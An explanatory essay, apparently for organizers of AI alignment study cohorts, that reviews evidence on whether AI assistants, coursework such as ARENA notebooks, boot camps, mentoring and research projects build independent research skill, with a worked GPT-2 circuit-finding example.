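The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, and the other twelve averaged about 33%. These groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able, in which case telling the others to ask for explanations wouldn't raise their scores as much.

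### When the tool helps

Most of the newer studies fit the idea that an AI assistant harms learning when it does the part of the work that would have taught the person something. Fan brings together several randomized trials. In one, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, and it went mainly to people who had asked for explanations. In others, with 1,222 participants in all, AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions. In a trial with 120 participants, those who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days than those who had studied traditionally.

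Fan points out that these experiments assigned people a tool, or access to one, but not how much of the thinking they did themselves. Some other trials come closer by assigning instructions for using the tool. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one with 95 undergraduates who were new to construction engineering. Students who were given a structured way to write their questions to the AI scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than students who had only lecture slides. Students with the same AI but no such guidance scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than the slides-only group. That is a large difference for guidance a study group could fit on one page, but it comes from a single small trial.

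Two experiments from autumn 2026 involve programming. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* reports that 29 students with ChatGPT averaged 89% on coding tasks, and 26 without it averaged 69%. Right afterwards, the students with ChatGPT remembered less of their work (41% against 53%), and only 48% could recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. The *AI Cosmos* trial randomly assigned 54 people to a plain chatbot, a chatbot told to act as a teacher, or a guided setting in which they wrote, ran and fixed code. People in the guided setting improved most on new problems, whether they started with high or low scores. Small trials by a system's own developers tend to favor that system, but the result fits what happened to the programmers who fixed their own errors.

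Withholding answers from students isn't always enough to help them learn. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which students solved a programming task alone, with a general chatbot, or with a tutor that gave advice but never the solution. Both AI groups scored better on the exercise and felt less frustrated, but neither learned more than the students without AI. In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, students who got only reflection questions often didn't act on them, while those who also got direct feedback revised their work more often.

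The strict standard of independent research ability allows AI tools, which alignment researchers may always have at work. But a researcher who lets agents write and run the code still has to notice when the result is wrong, and finding errors was the skill that suffered most in the Trio experiment. A better test for a cohort might let members use an assistant and give them an experiment with a hidden flaw, such as the longer angry prompts. Whether forgetting the details of one library makes anybody a worse researcher is still an open question.

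Members can attempt each exercise before asking for help, then ask the assistant to criticize their attempt. Fan reports a 968-person trial that used AI to judge and guide people as they practiced responding with empathy, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations. That result may not carry over to mathematics, but a group with no expert needs a critic more than another source of answers. Members should also redo an exercise a week later without help, because scores earned with an assistant overstate what people can do alone, as *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found with logic puzzles.

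Strong learners may have the least need for rules about AI use. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records suggested heavier reliance on AI improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users who had competed in the two main international student contests. The finding is a correlation, and guessing AI use from practice records is error-prone. Still, a bootcamp that rejects 94% of its applicants can probably let participants decide how to use AI assistants, while an open study group should be more careful.

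## Whether coursework carries over to independent research

Someone who can redo a modified exercise alone has learned the exercise, but that may or may not help them do research. Applying what one has learned to a different kind of task or in a different setting is called transfer. Since about 1900, psychologists have disagreed about how often it happens. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blame the dispute on researchers comparing very different things that they all called transfer.

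Their scheme has nine dimensions. Three describe what people carry over: the kind of skill, the change in performance that counts as success, and how much they have to remember without help. The other six describe how much the new situation differs from the original in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and form of task. Transfer is near when most of these stay the same and far when most of them change. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, gives the example of a student who learns some genetics and then, over the winter break, discusses with a relative whether a baby will have brown eyes. The subject and time are close to those of the course, but the place, purpose and form are not.

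Three tasks that a cohort member might try next lie at very different distances from an ARENA notebook:

| | Redoing an ARENA exercise | Replicating a new paper | Testing a question nobody has posed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | The same procedure | A known procedure, adapted | General principles, such as ruling out other explanations |
| Success | Fewer errors, less time | Matching the paper's result | Choosing a good approach |
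| Memory | Carrying out steps that the notebook names | Recognizing a method from a description | Recalling a method with no prompt |
| Subject | The same | Related | Possibly another branch of alignment |
| Time | Days or weeks later | Months later | Months or years later |
| Purpose | Practice | Checking somebody's result | Finding something out |
| Company | The same partner | Perhaps a new partner | Alone, or with colleagues who disagree |
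| Form | Filling gaps in code | Writing code from a description | Writing a plan, the code and a report |

The place is the only thing that hardly changes across the three tasks, since all of them happen on a laptop. Barnett and Ceci consider it a mistake to look for a single number for the size of far transfer, so there is no single answer to whether ARENA transfers. An organizer who checks that members can redo an exercise has tested only the first of the three tasks.

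According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, Barnett and Ceci think transfer is most likely when people apply a general principle to a specific task, the old and new tasks make similar demands, and people need to remember little. In the paper's memory course, which met these conditions, older adults who practiced linking names to faces also got better at linking names to occupations, while a control group did not. Research on a new question meets at most the first condition.

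### One exercise and its open-ended counterpart

The stated goal of *ARENA in 12 weeks* is to enable someone who has never trained a neural network to find and verify circuits inside GPT-2. The standard exercise is to find the circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The notebook loads the smallest GPT-2 model and supplies pairs of sentences. In one sentence John gives the drink, so the next word should be "Mary". In the other Mary gives it, so the next word should be "John". The learner measures the model's preference, which is its raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Then the learner runs the second sentence again, but replaces the output of one attention head with that head's output on the first sentence. (Attention heads are the components that move information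 between words, and this model has 144.) The effect of the replacement is

effect = (preference after replacement − preference on sentence 2) / (preference on sentence 1 − preference on sentence 2)

Suppose the preference is 3.5 on the first sentence, −3.5 on the second, and −1.4 after the replacement. This one head then restores 2.1 of the 7-point difference, or 30%. The learner repeats this for every head, finds that a few stand out, works out which heads feed into which others, and compares the result with a published circuit.

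*How ARENA course material gets made* explains that the writer of such a notebook replicates a paper, makes sure they understand it, and then turns the work into exercises. This set is meant to show people what exploratory analysis of a model looks like. So before a learner opens the notebook, someone has already found out that the experiment works and roughly what the result will be.

An open-ended version appears in *Interpreting Algorithmic Problems*, part of a list based on suggestions by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. The task is to train a three-layer model with only attention heads to complete the same kind of sentence, and to find out whether it can do this and whether it learns the same circuit as GPT-2.

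Suppose Tom, the quick programmer, finishes the notebook and tries this. He writes a script that produces thousands of training sentences in the form "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", with varying names. The model soon gets 99% right. But the right answer is always the first name, so the model may only have learned to copy the first name. The notebook prevents this by including sentences where the answer is the second name. Tom's code gives no error message, so he will find the problem only if he thinks to test sentences of that kind.

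After he fixes that, he has to decide what "the same circuit" means. GPT-2 has twelve layers and his model has three, so he can't match them head by head. He could count two heads as the same if they do the same job, but then he needs a test for what job a head does, and he has no solutions file to check whether his definition is sensible.

He also has to decide when to stop. If the model hasn't learned the task, three layers may be too few, or he may have chosen bad training settings. Another week of runs might show which, or be a waste. *ARENA in 12 weeks* labels some sections of each notebook as core and others as optional, and says groups needn't finish. A group that follows these labels never practices deciding when to stop.

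Even so, Tom hasn't had to choose the question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lets people filter Nanda's problems by difficulty and see which have published work, which someone is working on, and where people want help. A researcher with a new question has to find all of this out alone and judge whether the answer would matter to anyone. Indirect object identification makes this harder because many people have studied it, so an obvious follow-up may already have an answer.

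Replicating a new paper lies between coursework and independent research. The paper fixes the question and gives Tom a number to aim for, but no automatic tests. If he gets a different number, he has to work out whether the mistake is his or the paper's. ARENA's exercise writer also replicates a paper before writing each set, and so probably gets more practice at research than the learners do. A study group could choose a paper that has no notebook, replicate it, and write exercises for another group. The writer advises against starting from scratch and looks for existing code to browse, so a group could start with papers that have code and then move on to papers without it.

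### Why skills stay behind

*Transfer* divides the process into three steps: recognizing that something one knows is relevant, recalling it accurately, and applying it to the new case. Exercises mostly give practice in the last step. A notebook on replacing the outputs of attention heads never requires learners to recognize that this is the right method, because the title and instructions give the method.

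One remedy is to mix different types of problem. The review describes a trial by Rohrer and colleagues in 54 middle-school mathematics classes. Some students got worksheets with one type of problem at a time, while others got the same types mixed together and had to work out which method each problem needed. On a surprise test a month after practice ended, students who had the mixed worksheets averaged 61% and the others 38%. This is near transfer, because the test used new problems of familiar types, but the mixed worksheets gave practice in choosing a method, which notebooks leave out. A group could get a similar effect by shuffling exercises from three finished notebooks and removing the headings.

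Working through several examples that look different but rest on the same idea can also help people apply what they learn to new problems. In experiments by Gick and Holyoak, giving people several such examples helped them carry a solution from one problem to another. Stating the underlying principle, having them summarize it or showing them a diagram didn't. ARENA has enough material for this. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* lists twelve sets in the interpretability chapter, with models that complete sentences, check whether brackets balance, do modular arithmetic and play the board game Othello. Part-time groups that cover only one or two of these sets miss the chance to compare examples across them.

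Practice on one task doesn't always help with another on the same topic. The review contrasts two experiments on quizzes. In one, quizzes on bat wings helped students answer questions about the design of aircraft wings, which work on similar principles. In the other, quizzes on one idea in a textbook section about evolution did not help with a different idea from the same section. By the same logic, someone who has learned to find circuits may be no better at designing an evaluation, though both are alignment work.

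*Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* (LaFollette, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people practice a predictable task and then face an unpredictable one. In the experiment, 241 adults played a computer game, placing plants to collect energy from moving suns and to stop zombies. For some players, the colors and sizes of the suns and zombies always meant the same thing. For the others, the meanings changed every 50 moves. The current rules stayed on the screen, so nobody had to memorize them. After five rounds, half the players switched to the other version. Fixed rules made people more efficient during practice, but switching to changing rules disrupted their play. The game is very different from research, but LaFollette and colleagues cite many earlier experiments on movement, perception and thinking in which varied practice slowed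 people down at first and helped them generalize later.

### Boot camps for biologists

None of these experiments followed people into actual research. The most direct test so far comes from biology. Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, studied 294 people who started doctorates in the life sciences at 53 American universities in autumn 2014. Forty-eight of them attended a boot camp (two days to two weeks) or a summer bridge program (four to eight weeks) just before or just after their first year, and the rest did not. All had already been admitted to a doctoral program and would get years of training and supervision, so they were far more selected and supported than members of a self-organized cohort.

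Each student submitted a research proposal or report, written alone, before the doctorate and at the end of the first and second years. Two biologists with doctorates graded each text without knowing who had written it. They gave 0 to 3 points for each of 13 skills, such as forming a testable hypothesis, choosing controls, analyzing data and considering other explanations, and their grades agreed closely. The researchers also counted and verified publications, and surveyed students about their confidence, their sense of belonging and their relationships with advisers.

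They made 115 comparisons between the two groups. When they controlled only for gender, two differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. When they also controlled for ethnicity, international status and undergraduate research experience, four were. All of these favored the students who had not attended a course. If the courses had no effect, chance alone would produce about six such results in 115 comparisons, and none of the differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The courses had most often taught data analysis, programming, experimental design and writing, and the results for those skills were far from significant.

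The study was large enough to reliably detect a big benefit but not a small one. With groups of 48 and 246, a single comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.45 standard deviations, which is close to the average benefit of active learning over lectures. The chance falls to about 25% for a difference of 0.2. It is also lower for any one skill, because the comparisons included all 48 participants, even those who had not been taught that skill. Only 26 had been taught data analysis, for example. If the courses improved data analysis only for those 26, their gain would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations to have the same 80% chance of being detected.

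Feldon and colleagues had expected to find no effect, and offer two explanations. The first is that people learn more when they spread practice out. In an experiment they cite, students who took a statistics course over six months understood it better than students who covered the same material in eight weeks. That favors weekly study groups over intensive bootcamps. The second is that research skills may develop in a certain order. Some evidence suggests that graduate students improve little at experimental design and data analysis until they can use the literature to frame a study and form a testable hypothesis. If the same holds in machine learning, a reading group may prepare people for ARENA's notebooks better than it appears to, because it gives them some of the background they need to use the methods.

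### Objections and later studies

Students weren't assigned to courses at random, and universities may have sent the ones who needed the most help. In that case, a course might have done a lot of good just by bringing them level with the others. The added controls were meant to deal with this, and some analyses also took account of text from before the doctorate, but Feldon and colleagues acknowledge that an observational study has limits. If keener students volunteered for extra courses instead, they should have come out ahead even if the courses were useless, which would make the null result more discouraging. Another 23 students left the study when they left their doctorates, so it can't show whether the courses helped people to stay.

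The fullest reply came from the Carpentries, a volunteer organization that teaches researchers programming and data skills in two-day workshops. Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, argues that the study lumped together courses with different aims. A grant-writing course and a statistics course might each have worked, and the average could still show no effect. The numbers above support this objection. Word also suspects that two years is too early to judge a doctoral student's writing, and points out that the study can't show which kinds of course work better. Martin (2017), a bioinformatics lecturer at the University of Dundee, also objects to the small numbers in *Response to "Null effects of bootcamps ..." paper*, and distinguishes knowing that one could develop a skill from having developed it.

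Most importantly, Word points out that these students went straight into years of training that covered much of the same ground, so any head start could vanish as their classmates caught up. Most Carpentries learners have no such training ahead of them, and neither do most people in an open alignment study group. The study's findings therefore apply more to ARENA participants who are already doing doctorates than to a programmer who joins a group in the evenings.

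The 13 skills that the graders assessed did not include programming, which 23 of the 48 participants had been taught and which is most of what ARENA teaches. A student could have become a much better programmer without writing a better proposal. But the graders did assess skills such as choosing controls and considering other explanations, which Tom lacked when his model learned to copy the first name.

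Coursework probably carries over to research more easily in machine learning than in laboratory biology. A learner can run an experiment in minutes on the same software that researchers use, while a biologist may wait weeks for a result and needs equipment that a short course can't provide. Technical practice in a machine learning course is therefore closer to research work. These advantages help much less with choosing a question or interpreting a result, so the biology study is probably a better guide to those skills than to coding.

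Studies that find benefits from short courses tend to measure outcomes closer to the course. Of the 530 former learners The Carpentries surveyed, 77% felt more confident with the tools, 54% had made their analyses more reproducible, and more used the tools daily than before. These are useful changes in working habits, but the survey has the same weaknesses as ARENA's, and people who had stopped programming had less reason to reply. Word reasonably defends self-reports for outcomes like confidence and daily habits, but self-reports can't show whether anyone's research improved.

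*The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of short courses for trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons, found benefits to knowledge and skill for up to six months and uncertain effects after that. Those courses simulate emergencies that the trainees will soon face, so the training is about as similar to the job as a course can be. A course can't prepare people for research on a new question in the same way, because its instructors can't simulate a problem they haven't thought of.

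Williams, Tractenberg and colleagues (2023) make 14 recommendations for improving short courses in the life sciences in *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training*, and accept that these courses have unsolved problems with effectiveness. *Modular, focused data science education improves biomedical learners' abilities* (2025) reports gains from a newer program for biomedical researchers, but also reports that data science courses have multiplied without robust studies of whether they work. Longer programs may do better. In *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact* (2026), students on a two-year program had higher ratings of research skills and more publications than students on an accelerated one-year program, though they were no more likely to go to graduate school. They also had an extra year to publish,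 and the two programs may have attracted different students.

### Preparing people to learn

A defender of study cohorts could accept all of this and reply that a cohort can help without teaching research. It could give people the vocabulary to follow a paper, familiarity with the tools, and a way to meet potential mentors, so they learn faster once they start doing research. The Carpentries make a similar argument about their workshops, since they expect learners to acquire most of their skill later, on their own.

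Bransford and Schwartz's *Rethinking Transfer* proposed the idea of preparation for future learning, meaning how well earlier learning equips people to learn new things. Ordinary tests give people a problem but no chance to learn, so they measure only what people can already do. In an experiment described by Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005) in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, fifth-graders and college students had to plan how to increase the number of bald eagles in their state. Both groups' plans were poor. When asked what they would like to know, the fifth-graders asked what eagles eat and how big they are, while the college students asked what kinds of ecosystem support eagles and what had caused the decline. The questions showed an advantage that the plans had not, but nobody checked whether the college students then learned faster.

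In a second experiment, some undergraduates analyzed simplified data from classic memory experiments and drew graphs, while others read and summarized a chapter about the same experiments. The students who had summarized the chapter did better on a true-or-false quiz. A few days later both groups heard the same lecture. The students who had analyzed data learned more from it and did better at applying the theories to a new problem.

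If this holds for alignment, how a cohort spends its time matters. A reading group that summarizes papers is like the students who did well on the quiz but learned less from the lecture. The group could instead spend an hour looking for patterns in a model's raw transcripts before reading the researchers' conclusions. This exercise would cost nothing and need no expert present, though someone who knows the subject would have to explain the patterns afterwards or choose a good paper that does.

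A defender of this argument can excuse any disappointing result by saying that the benefit will come later. To be testable, the argument has to predict that people who took the course will learn faster from the same later training. The biology study comes close to testing this, because its participants went on to two years of doctoral training alongside classmates who hadn't attended a course. The participants showed no sign of pulling ahead, and they didn't feel more at home in their field or report better relationships with their advisers. This also weakens Word's point about later training, at least for anyone who defends courses as preparation, since that training ought to increase a prepared student's lead. However, the study would have missed a small advantage, and it covers courses that taught methods to people who already had a place in a laboratory.

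For a better test, organizers could randomly assign applicants to start a cohort now or in three months. After the first group finishes, both groups would get the same two days of instruction in a method the cohort didn't cover, then apply it to a problem that nobody had prepared for them. A researcher who didn't know who was in which group would grade the results. With about 64 people in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Several local groups would have to pool their members to reach that number.

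A single study group can use a simpler test based on the eagle experiment. Before the first meeting and after the last, each member reads a short description of an unfamiliar alignment problem and writes down the questions they would want answered before working on it. Someone outside the group then ranks the questions without knowing when each member wrote them. Better questions at the end would suggest that members have learned to see what matters in a problem, but wouldn't show that they can answer the questions.

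If the benefit of a cohort is vocabulary, former members should understand a new paper better than equally able people who haven't been in one. If the benefit is familiarity with tools, they should get a first experiment running faster, which is easy to measure, although AI assistants have probably reduced this advantage. Access to mentors is separate from whether coursework carries over, since an introduction can help someone who has learned nothing. To show that access helps, an organizer would have to check whether established researchers agree to supervise former members more often than other people of equal skill. Self-organized cohorts can rarely offer such introductions, so the argument for them depends mostly on vocabulary and tools.

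## Which design features go with research ability

The boot camp study compared biology students who had taken a short course with students who hadn't, regardless of what the course contained. An organizer also has to decide what to include, such as a mentor, a project, a timetable, or just a free room with a whiteboard. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on alignment learners that changes one of these and keeps the rest the same, so the evidence comes mostly from laboratories, classrooms and a jobs program in Poland. Some researchers graded research writing or plans for an experiment. Others measured research ability less directly by counting publications, degrees or jobs, which depend on a lot besides ability.

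### Working alongside experienced researchers

Mentored research programs assume that people learn research from somebody who does it. For doctoral students in the sciences, that person is supposed to be the adviser, the professor who runs the laboratory. In *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019) tested whether students do learn research from their advisers. For four years they followed 336 biology students, the same intake as in the boot camp study, and again had graders score each student's own research writing every year without knowing who wrote it.

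In their second year, after settling in a laboratory, the students marked who took part in each of ten lab activities, such as discussing ideas in the field and designing experiments. The options were the adviser, other professors, postdocs (researchers who recently finished a doctorate), senior and junior students, technicians and undergraduates.

About 35% of the students improved steadily over the four years, while about half stayed level or got slightly worse. The students had full-time training and an adviser, so it would be unrealistic to expect much from eight weeks of evening meetings.

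Students' reports of what their advisers did didn't predict who improved. Students were more likely to improve if postdocs joined their laboratory's discussions, with an odds ratio of 4.2. Feldon and colleagues describe these students as over four times as likely to improve, but that misinterprets the odds ratio. If 20% of students without such postdocs improved steadily, an odds ratio of 4.2 implies that about 51% of students with them did, which is about two and a half times the share. In some years, students were also more likely to improve if senior students took part in discussions or worked with the research literature.

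These numbers are uncertain. The researchers tested 78 possible predictors against each of three measures of growth. Four links remained significant after correction for that many tests, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio of 4.2 is 1.6 to 11.1. Only 7% of students, about twenty people, moved up a skill group or stayed in the top one in the final year, so the results for that year depend on very few cases. By then 57% of the writing scores were missing. The students themselves also reported who did what, and those already doing well may have talked to the postdocs more and noticed more of what they did.

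The study also doesn't show that students can do without an adviser, because all of them had one. Advisers hire the postdocs and pay for the equipment. They probably also take part in discussions in nearly every laboratory, so their participation would vary too little to predict much. But the result does suggest that day-to-day help can come from somebody only a few years ahead. In interviews, students most often mentioned postdocs teaching them techniques and giving feedback on their work. Senior alignment researchers have little time to supervise, but a doctoral student or a recent MATS participant might be willing to join a study group's weekly discussion, which would give a group of beginners the more experienced member it lacks.

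### Two years among the best

A much larger study followed doctors through their whole careers. During the Vietnam War, the United States drafted about two thirds of each year's medical graduates. They could meet the obligation by doing research for two or three years at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and many applied who would otherwise have had little interest in research. The doctors who served there later called themselves the Yellow Berets.

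*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) traced 3,075 men who applied to the program between 1965 and 1975 and got as far as an interview. The 1,929 who attended published an average of 78 articles over their careers, compared with 37 for the 1,146 who did not attend. Seven attendees won a Nobel Prize, and none of the others did.

NIH was trying to pick promising researchers, so part of this gap existed before anyone arrived. To remove that part, the researchers estimated each applicant's probability of attending, *e*, from facts such as his medical school, honors and earlier publications. They weighted each attendee by 1/*e* and each non-attendee by 1/(1 − *e*). A man who looked 80% likely to attend but didn't counts as five people, because he stands in for the many similar men who did attend. An attendee with the same probability counts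 as 1.25. After their training, attendees published 93% more than non-attendees without the weights and 60% to 68% more with them.

Attendees were also 15 to 21 percentage points more likely to start out in a research job. Doctors who only treat patients seldom publish, so this accounts for a large part of the publication gap. Among men who began their careers in research, the differences were much smaller, in some cases half as large. The NIH program seems to have worked largely by turning doctors into researchers, and only partly by improving people who would have gone into research anyway.

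Weighting can't correct for anything the interviewers noticed but nobody wrote down. Azoulay and colleagues considered using draft lottery numbers, which were assigned by birth date, as a natural experiment, but the numbers didn't predict who attended. They argue instead that interviewers can't have noticed much. In 1979 the Texas legislature made a medical school in Houston admit 50 applicants it had rejected after interviews, and these students did about as well as their classmates. The NIH effect was also at least as large among the 1,829 applicants with no publications, whose records gave interviewers little to judge them by.

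Men who stayed for three years published 101% more than non-attendees, compared with 48% more for those who stayed two. This is some evidence for longer programs, but part of the difference is selection, because after two years the supervisors knew whom they wanted to keep.

Even if the whole effect is real, it is hard to say which part of the program caused it. Participants simultaneously had supervisors, plentiful money, evening courses and the company of some of the best young doctors in the country. They also spent only about half a year longer in training than the other applicants, many of whom did research elsewhere, so the comparison is mostly between an exceptional place to train and ordinary ones. Azoulay and colleagues add that later attempts to copy the model have not been particularly successful. MATS offers several of the same features, but for ten weeks. According to a later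 summary by Azoulay and colleagues, attendees also went on to mentor more trainees who became successful researchers, which would matter a lot in a field short of supervisors.

Undergraduates who work with researchers also seem more likely to earn PhDs. In *Broadening participation*, Woodcock, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) followed 743 American students, most of them Black or Hispanic, from 2005 to 2025. Some had joined one of two NIH-funded programs, which typically gave them a professor as a mentor, research experience, help preparing for graduate school, and money. The researchers matched them with students outside the programs on eleven characteristics, including grades and how strongly they intended to become researchers. In the larger program, 20% of participants earned a PhD, compared with 10% of the matched students. In the more selective one, the figures were 34% and 15%.

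Matching on intentions is a strength, since the people who join programs tend to be keen already. Participants in the selective program still started with slightly higher grades, but the effect remained when the researchers adjusted for grades and intentions. The programs provided mentoring and money together, however, so the effects of the two can't be separated. A PhD is also only a rough sign of research ability, especially as half of the biology students above didn't visibly improve during theirs.

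### A project of one's own

Linn, Palmer and colleagues (2015) report in *Undergraduate research experiences* that most undergraduates rate research experiences highly. *Course-based Undergraduate Research Experiences* summarizes criticisms of much of the research on these experiences. Many studies have students judge their own gains, lack a comparison group, and ignore the differences between students who seek out research and those who don't.

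Some universities now build research into ordinary courses, so that a whole class works on unanswered questions. This allows a fairer comparison, because students don't have to compete for a place in a laboratory. *Length of course-based undergraduate research experiences (CURE) impacts student learning* (DeChenne-Peters, Rakus et al., 2023) compared three kinds of laboratory course at 19 American institutions, with 1,478 students. In conventional courses, students either followed set exercises or worked out their own way to a result the instructor already knew. The other two kinds included a research project, which lasted about six weeks in one and the whole semester in the other. All the projects concerned the same enzyme and began with students developing a hypothesis about it.

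On the first and last days, students read a description of a problem and wrote down how they would design an experiment to investigate it. Professors from other institutions gave one point for each of ten elements of good design. After adjustment for first-day scores, students who had done a semester-long project scored higher than students in ordinary courses. The scores of students who had done a six-week project did not differ reliably from those of either group.

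Two other measures did not show this difference. Scores on a multiple-choice test of scientific literacy were similar in all three kinds of course, as were students' average ratings of how much they had gained. Students in the semester-long projects did agree more strongly that their course was a good way to learn about the research process. But an organizer who relied on a typical survey of learning gains would have concluded that the projects made no difference.

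The researchers didn't assign students to courses at random, and the courses ranged from first-year to final-year classes. The instructors of the research courses belonged to a network devoted to this kind of teaching, so they may have been keener than average. The analysis of experimental design covered only 1,044 of the students, and when two professors scored the same answer, their scores correlated at only about 0.7. With this much noise, a small benefit from the six-week projects would have been hard to detect.

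A longer project gives people time to get something wrong and try again. Instructors of the semester-long courses were the most likely to report that students designed experiments and decided what to investigate next. Tom first worked through a notebook that made these decisions for him, then had to make them himself when he trained his own model. Ordinary laboratory courses also make these decisions for students. *An introductory biology research-rich laboratory course shows improvements in students' research skills* describes one in which students followed a detailed manual through a new topic each week. They formed a few hypotheses and graphed some data, but did not do background research, design experiments, run statistical analyses or present their work.

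BlueDot's project phase takes about 20 hours, roughly as long as six weekly three-hour lab sessions. This study gives no good reason to expect a project of that length to make people better at designing experiments, but the project may still be worth doing because it gives them something to show.

Research courses may also help people persist. In *Faculty curriculum development to open the gates to STEM*, students who took them early in their degrees were more likely than matched students to stay in science and engineering, and the difference was larger after two years than after one. Persistence isn't the same as skill, but people who leave in the first year have little time to develop it.

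A self-organized cohort is free to give itself a project, but choosing one is hard. In the enzyme courses, instructors had done much of this in advance. They had picked the enzyme, and the shorter projects used existing material so that students were sure to have some data to analyze. A study group could copy this by agreeing on one small model and one set of tests, then having each member study a different question about the model. Members would then know enough about each other's projects to spot some of the mistakes, but they would still lack someone who could tell them at the start that a question has an obvious answer.

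### How much help beginners need

Education researchers have argued for decades about how much beginners should discover for themselves. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argue in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006) that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A beginner searching for a solution uses that capacity on the search and may reach the answer without learning the method. Beginners therefore tend to learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems unaided. This advantage shrinks, and can disappear, as people learn more about the subject.

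Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn replied in 2007 that the article lumped together very different ways of teaching. In problem-based learning, for example, students begin with a problem, but a tutor questions them as they work, and teachers structure the task and supply information when needed. Such courses are not minimally guided, so evidence against minimal guidance doesn't count against them.

The two sides disagree about how much help students in these courses get and how well the courses work. Neither recommends leaving beginners without guidance, which is roughly the situation of a group that sets out to "do alignment research" with no notebooks and nobody who knows the subject. ARENA's notebooks, with their hints and solutions, provide much of the guidance that Kirschner, Sweller and Clark recommend.

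The evidence on when to explain an idea is far more direct. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* combines 53 studies comparing students who tried a problem before the teacher explained the idea with students who got the explanation first. Trying first improved learning by 0.36 standard deviations (95% interval 0.20 to 0.51), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 64th percentile. The benefit was up to 0.58 in studies that closely followed a design called productive failure, in which students attempt a problem they can't yet solve, mostly fail, and then get a proper lesson on it.

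In Times Higher Education, the researchers describe the benefit as nearly twice that of a year with a good teacher. This comparison is generous, because scores rise much more easily on a test of one newly taught concept than on a broad year-end exam. Most of the students were in secondary school or college. They were tested on concepts in mathematics, science and medicine, but not on whether they became better at research.

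Students don't seem to need much help while they struggle with a problem. In *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), which covers 118 comparisons, extra support during the attempt changed how much students learned by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. This is good news for groups with no expert, as long as they get a good explanation afterwards. In every one of these designs, a teacher who knew the answer gave that explanation.

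*ARENA in 12 weeks* uses the opposite order, with members reading an explainer at home and then meeting to work through the notebook. A group could easily reverse this. Before reading about replacing the outputs of attention heads, members could spend half an hour working out how they would discover which parts of GPT-2 choose "Mary" over "John". Most of their ideas would fail, but they would then read the explainer knowing what problem the method solves. An open research question has no explainer, so a beginner's failed attempt is useful only if somebody more experienced reads it and points out what went wrong.

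### Mentors and portfolios in Poland

None of these studies assigned mentors at random. Athey and Palikot (2022), in *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women*, did so, although their outcome was a technology job and not research. They worked with Dare IT, a Polish organization that helps women who already have some technical skills to find such jobs. It ran two programs:

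- **Mentoring** paired each participant with an experienced woman in technology for four months of weekly one-on-one sessions. Each mentor named the two applicants she liked best, and the researchers randomly gave one of them the place.
- **Challenges** was an online course of six assignments, one every two weeks, which people in the industry had designed and on which participants got expert feedback. The assignments added up to a finished project, such as the design of an app, that participants could show to employers. The researchers chose participants at random from the applicants, and the program cost about $15 per person.

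A year later, 61% of the mentored women had technology jobs, compared with 46% of the women whom mentors had liked but who didn't get a place, a gain of 15 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 26). For Challenges the figures were 38% and 27%, a gain of 11 points (about 2 to 20), even though more than a fifth of the women who got a place never submitted an assignment. Challenges cost $15 per woman, or about $140 for each additional woman in a technology job.

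The trials don't show whether mentoring or self-directed work is better. The gain from mentoring was four points larger, but the standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points, and the two gains come from separate trials with different applicants. Mentors had handpicked the women in one trial, which is probably why even those without a mentor did so well.

The programs seem to have helped in different ways. Mentored women gained about 53 more LinkedIn connections than women without a mentor, while Challenges had no detectable effect on connections. Mentoring raised employment by 26 percentage points among women from small towns but by only 3 in Warsaw, though this difference is uncertain. Challenges helped most among women with less than five years of work experience, who had little else to show an employer.

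Much of this probably reflects who hears of a candidate and what she can show them, rather than her ability. A mentor who arranges an interview can get someone a job without teaching her anything. The mentors also reviewed code and coached people for interviews, so some participants may have become more skilled, but Athey and Palikot didn't test for that.

A portfolio could still help study group members whom no established researcher has watched at work, though probably less than in Poland, because alignment employers told MATS that they trust references more than publications. A self-organized cohort could write its own practical assignments, but it would have more trouble making them realistic or finding someone in the field to judge them.

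In the Polish trial, mentors who had long careers or had managed people tended to pick women with weaker prospects, and their mentees gained more. Less experienced mentors preferred applicants who already looked employable.

### Peers and free time

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs. Of the 72 who answered, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. This is surprising for a program built around mentors, and organizers of study groups might take it as support for doing without mentors.

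That would be a mistake, because the gap comes to about seven people and fewer than half of the alumni replied. The mentorship figure also averages over very different mentors. Mentors who gave less value generally had very little time for their participants or little mentoring experience, while those who gave the most had plenty of both. The ratings also come from MATS participants, who passed a hard selection process and spent their days around others like themselves. An open study group can't expect the same from its members.

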